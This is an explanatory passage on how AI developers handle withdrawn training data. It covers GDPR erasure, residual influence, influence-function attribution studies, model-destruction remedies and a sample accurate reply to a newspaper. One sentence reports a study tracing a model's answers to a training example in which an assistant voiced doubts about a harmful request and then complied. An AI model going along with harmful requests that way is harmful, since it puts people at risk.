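The woman never consented, so she has no consent to withdraw under Article 7(3). If the developer relies on legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21 and ask for erasure under Article 17 in the same letter. She has good reasons to object because she is a private person, and a published address could expose her to people angry about the planning dispute. The developer would struggle to show a compelling need for her house number, though it would have a better argument for keeping her bakery's address.

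She should include the article's headline and a prompt that produces her address, so that the developer can't claim it is unable to find her data. The developer normally has a month to respond, with up to two more months for a complex request. It should delete the address from its training files, its index and any agent memory it controls, even if the newspaper's licence is still in force, because a contract between the two companies does not remove her rights.

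She can also ask the developer who received the report, which is probably her best chance of learning about the customer's agent. Article 19 requires the developer to tell those recipients about the erasure. If the customer is a business, it will usually be the controller of the agent's note, and she can send it the same erasure request. If the customer is a private individual using the agent for purely personal purposes, the GDPR doesn't apply to them. The newspaper may be able to keep the original article online because the law has exemptions for journalism.

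For the weights, much depends on whether the model reveals her address. If it does so in response to ordinary questions, the developer can hardly call the risk insignificant under the EDPB's test, and would have to argue that using a filter now and a cleaner model later is proportionate. Even on Hamburg's view, she has rights over the answer that a user sees, so under both positions the developer must stop the product from giving out her address. The disagreement matters more for published weights, which a filter can't protect.

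## Who answers for the influence that remains

Suppose the developer has cleared its index, edited the weights and added a filter, but will not train its next model for nine months. The current model still differs in some ways from one that never saw the newspaper's articles. These differences are residual influence, which is any effect that withdrawn data has on a system after someone has tried to remove the data. Residual influence can take three forms.

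*Recoverable content* is text or facts that someone could still extract from the system, such as the woman's address. *A contribution to general ability* is anything the model does better because it trained on the articles, such as explaining how planning appeals work. *An effect on a particular decision* is a choice that a person or an agent made using the data. If the customer is a housebuilder whose agent has already sent a letter to 14 Mill Lane, deleting the data from every store won't undo that.

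A very small influence can do serious harm, as the woman's address shows. A contribution to general ability is worth arguing over only if it is large enough to have value. Only the housebuilder can make amends for the letter.

### Estimating what a source contributed

The most direct method is a leave-one-out test, in which a developer retrains the model without one text and checks how an output changes. Each test of the developer's model would cost $7.4 million. The result would also be unreliable because, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out, it is highly sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Removing one article from 10 billion records could easily affect the output less than changing the random seed.

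Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining:

change in the output's error ≈ (1/N) × g_output · H⁻¹ g_text

Here N is the number of training texts, g_text is the gradient of the error on the text in question, and g_output is the gradient of the error on the output. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. The gradient g_text measures the text's pull on each weight. Removing the text shifts the weights, but less where H is large, because a shift there would raise the error on the other texts more. Multiplying by g_output converts the shift into a change in the output.

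For example, a model might have two weights, with g_output = (2, 1), g_text = (3, −1), and a curvature of 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second. The result is 2 × 3/1 + 1 × (−1)/4 = 5.75. With 1,000 training texts, removing this one should raise the output's error by about 0.006.

The Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion rows and 70 billion columns, so nobody calculates it in full. The crudest form of gradient-based tracing leaves it out and checks only whether the two gradients point the same way. TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it, and other methods compare gradients at several points saved during training. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of language models.

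In *LoRIF* (2026), Li, Le and colleagues compressed the stored gradients enough to trace the outputs of the 70-billion-weight Apertus model to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. An AI judge rated the top-ranked example completely irrelevant for 16.0% of 1,000 queries, compared with 41.3% for an earlier method. These figures only approximate error rates, because a text can influence an answer without resembling it. On a smaller model, the method traced answers on many sensitive subjects to a single example in which an assistant voiced doubts about a harmful request and then complied. But the newspaper's articles are in the pretraining data, which has more than 2,000 times as many records as the Apertus test covered.

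Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether methods for finding influential training texts pick the right ones. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and matching models without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the full model had learned, they used each method to pick the ten most influential sentences. In one collection of text, at most 35% of those sentences contained both halves of the fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. The search was easier than a real one because it covered only 5 million other sentences.

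Some of the remaining sentences may have helped the model, because it can guess an answer from how often a name appears. Others look like mistakes. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A scheme that paid sources by these rankings might pay publishers for such fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

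The removal test also shows how an average can hide individual effects. Without the removed sentences, accuracy on well-supported Wikipedia facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. But the model lost 261 facts and, judging by the totals, gained about 160 others. Some gains came from removing a competing answer. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

Some methods for tracing a fact to its training documents also do worse when many documents state it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on invented facts, so the source documents for each fact were known. When one document stated each fact, a common method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents did, it found under 10%. A method that models the Hessian more closely fell from 70% to 45%.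 Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive invented names.

Part of the problem was that a model's error has almost no gradient on words it already predicts confidently, and those can be the words that state the fact. Yu and colleagues corrected for this and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test, these changes raised the share of correct documents that the simplest method found from 1% to 100%. The correction also helped on an outside benchmark, though by less.

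Even a good influence ranking may not predict the effect of removing data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effect of changing the data. *DataDignity* (2026) treats a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, but warns against reading it as proof that the document caused the answer.

### How small effects add up

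The newspaper wants to know about 5,000 articles together, and the usual shortcut is to add up the separate estimates. This fails when texts overlap, as in the earlier example of an address printed in two articles. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, therefore add a term for each pair of texts:

effect of removing a group ≈ sum of separate effects + sum of interactions between pairs

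For *n* texts that all push the weights the same way, the first sum grows with *n* and the second with *n*². Suppose the effect is *n* + 0.01*n*², in arbitrary units. Removing 100 texts then has an effect of 200, twice what the separate effects suggest. Removing 5,000 has an effect of 255,000, which is 51 times what the separate effects suggest. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the second figure shows the direction of the shortcut's error but not its size. Heo and colleagues found that estimates with the extra term matched real retraining much better, but they tested this only on small models.

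The aggregation problem is that a developer could truthfully tell each of thousands of sources that removing its data would make no measurable difference, even though removing all of their data would change the model a great deal.

### What the developer might owe

Some people hold that withdrawing consent ends only future use. The developer had a licence when it trained the model and spent millions of dollars relying on it. A reader who cancels a newspaper subscription keeps what they learned from the paper, and on this view the developer may do the same. LinkedIn takes this position in its notice to users, and the GDPR gives it some support, since withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The view is weak on what counts as future use, because the developer will keep selling the model's answers after the licence ends.

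Others reply that every use of the model continues the use of the data. If the articles improve the model's answers today, the developer is still profiting from them and should either retrain the model or pay. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) sketches how payment might work for a creative writing assistant. Writers would receive a licence fee for all training data, plus small payments whenever the model's suggestions closely resembled rare elements of their work, but nothing extra for grammar checks. The company running the assistant would take a share.

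That scheme is for writers who agree to take part, and a newspaper that has withdrawn might object that it asked for the use to stop. The payments could also be tiny. If a developer set aside $1 billion a year and divided it by token count, the newspaper would receive $400 a year for its 4 million tokens out of 10 trillion, and the planning report's share would be 8 cents. Paying by influence instead would depend on the unreliable rankings above.

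Some take a stricter view, mainly about data that a company took or kept wrongly, and argue that the company should destroy any model built on it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The legal scholar Tiffany Li, cited in Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), argues that deleting data is not enough if the models survive, and suggests a right under privacy law to have them destroyed. Supporters also argue that fines have failed to deter large technology companies.

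Wilf-Townsend accepts that destroying a model can deter misconduct and prevent continuing harm, but he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The FTC's orders cover models derived "in whole or in part" from the data, so a company could have to destroy a model worth billions because of one 500-word blog post used unlawfully. Even Shakespeare's complete works would make up only about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4. Anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement unrelated to the harm. Li also acknowledges that the remedy could hurt smaller companies.

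Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that destroying a model may burden innocent businesses while doing little harm to the wrongdoer, because many companies contribute to one AI system and many products can depend on one model. For example, a school whose tutoring software ran on the model would lose that software, though it had no part in collecting the data.

The remaining view is that a developer's duty should be proportional to the harm. The developer must prevent disclosure now and leave the data out of its next model, and must do more only where the harm justifies it. Wilf-Townsend proposes a similar test for courts. A judge would first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, destroying the model would probably be fair. Otherwise, the judge would consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer, and whether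 a narrower remedy would work. The danger of a proportional duty is that developers who assess the harm themselves will judge it to be small, and that they have no deadline for the next model.

### What medical research does

UK Biobank holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers. If a volunteer withdraws and asks for no further use, UK Biobank stops supplying their data for new research and destroys their samples where it can. It also tells researchers whom to leave out of later analyses, but completed analyses stay as they are. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases and biobanks, also applies withdrawal to future use.

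This rule gives developers only partial support for keeping a finished model. A published average reveals almost nothing about one volunteer, whereas a model may reproduce an article. Researchers have reason to leave a completed study alone because changing it would falsify the record of what they found, but a developer could keep an old model as a record without selling access to it. The volunteers also knew the rule when they joined, while the woman never agreed to anything.

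The biobank precedent fits general ability fairly well, since what the model learned about planning appeals resembles a finding drawn from many people's data. Recoverable content is more like a stored sample, which a biobank would try to destroy. After someone withdraws, a biobank also excludes their data from its next analysis, and the equivalent for a developer is to exclude it from the next training run.

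### One source, then thousands

When the newspaper withdraws alone, its contribution to general ability is probably too small to measure, and retraining to remove it would cost $7.4 million. Destroying the model would cost other people even more, and would be hard to justify as a penalty because the newspaper had licensed the articles. Ending future use seems enough for this part of the influence.

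A negligible effect on the model's ability doesn't justify refusing a removal request if the content is recoverable. The woman's report is 800 tokens long and contributes practically nothing to the model's ability, but the model may still disclose her address, which is what her request was about. The scaled duty handles her case best, provided that the filter works and the developer keeps testing it.

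Suppose 10,000 similar newspapers withdraw over two years. Together they supplied 40 billion tokens, which is only 0.4% of the training data but might account for most of what the model learned about local affairs. Under the future-use view, the number of withdrawals makes no difference, because each use is still lawful. The developer could keep selling knowledge of a whole subject after nearly everyone who supplied it had withdrawn.

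Retraining looks much more reasonable here. One run would cover all the newspapers, at $740 each. Paying each of them $400 a year would total $4 million annually, which would exceed the cost of retraining in less than two years. Destroying the model is still hard to defend if the original use was lawful. If it wasn't, even Wilf-Townsend allows that deletion might be justified for a model whose training infringed copyright in huge portions of the data.

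The scaled duty works only if the developer counts withdrawals together, because no single withdrawal will ever be large enough to require action. The developer could keep a running total since the last training run and publish the total at which it will retrain.

The developer could also measure the joint effect of the newspapers' articles on a small model. At the prices used earlier, training a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens costs about $2,100, so the developer could afford several runs with the articles and several without. A small model may not show everything that a large one would lose, but the comparison would be better evidence than 10,000 separate estimates of nearly zero.

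### Who controls what

So far the developer has also run the question-answering product. Often a different company, the deployer, builds a product on a developer's model and rents its index or memory store from a supplier. Each of them controls part of what remains:

| Party | What it controls | What it could log | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training files, weights, filters on its own service | The sources in each training run; withdrawals since then | Which models used the articles, and when it will retire them |
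| Deployer | Choice of model, its own filters, what the product remembers | The model version and retrieved passages behind each answer | Whether its product still uses an affected model |
| Index or memory supplier | Storage, replicas, backups | Deletions, disk cleanups, lineage | When the contents leave its disks and backups |
| User | Saved notes, exported files, decisions | What an agent did because of a note | Whether they have deleted their copies |

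If the product gives out the woman's address, it can be hard to establish who is responsible, because the deployer may blame the model and the developer may blame the index. A log of the passages and saved notes used for each answer would often settle this. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes retrieval systems, which can preserve the link between an answer and its source, from training, where someone has to infer it. If no logged passage or note contained the address, it probably came from the model.

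The deployer usually can't investigate further. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) points out that methods for tracing an output to its training data need access to the model's internals, which most developers of commercial models don't give their customers. The newspaper can't run these methods either. The developer is therefore often the only party that can, and it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

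Filters can leave a similar gap, because the developer's filter may cover its own chatbot but not a deployer that calls the model directly, and each may assume that the other is blocking the address. A supplier may also confirm that it has run a delete command while the text is still in its backups, and the deployer may pass that confirmation to the newspaper as proof of erasure. Contracts could prevent both mistakes by stating who filters what and defining "deleted" to include backups.

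The influence that remains is hardest to trace in decisions. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external actions should remain traceable to the stored item that authorised them. For each item, they suggest asking where it came from, who may use it, what gives it authority over an action, and whether anyone can undo its effects. In their pilot test, they found that current memory products don't expose some of the information needed to answer these questions. They describe rollback (returning an agent to an earlier state and repairing what followed) as the rarest capability in the systems they reviewed.

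This need for a trail conflicts with deletion. If the housebuilder erases the note and every reference to it, nobody can later find out why the agent wrote to 14 Mill Lane. The housebuilder could instead erase the address but keep the note's identifier and date, and a list of the actions that relied on it. It could then review those actions and apologise for the letter.

Each party should answer for the part it controls, but the newspaper can't be expected to find them all. The developer took the articles and knows which deployers it supplied, so it is the natural party to pass on the withdrawal and report who has confirmed it. This gives the newspaper one place to ask, though the developer isn't responsible for a housebuilder that ignores the message.

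### An accurate reply to the newspaper

"We have deleted your data" would be false while the model that trained on the articles is still running. "Your articles no longer influence our model" is a claim that no current test could support. "Their effect is negligible" might be true of general ability, but the developer would have to say how it had measured that. With invented dates and results, an accurate reply might read:

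> On 1 March we removed your 5,000 articles from our retrieval index and cleared all cached answers. Backups made before that date still contain the articles and will expire by 30 May. We have also removed the articles from our training files and blocked our crawlers from collecting them again. The block catches exact reprints and long quotations but will miss most paraphrases. Our current model was trained on your articles, and we have not retrained it. We edited it and added a filter. Before the edit, it reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from each of 37 articles. In the same tests, the version our customers now use reproduced none, but the text may still be recoverable. We cannot reliably measure what your articles contribute to the model's general ability. We are testing the combined effect of removing the work of all 212 publishers that have withdrawn since it was trained, and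 will send you the result. We plan to release a model trained without your articles in December and to retire the current one within 60 days of that. If the date changes, we will tell you. Our records show that 64 customers received passages from your articles. We have asked them to delete their copies and any notes written from them, and 41 have confirmed. We cannot inspect their accounts or reverse decisions they have already made.
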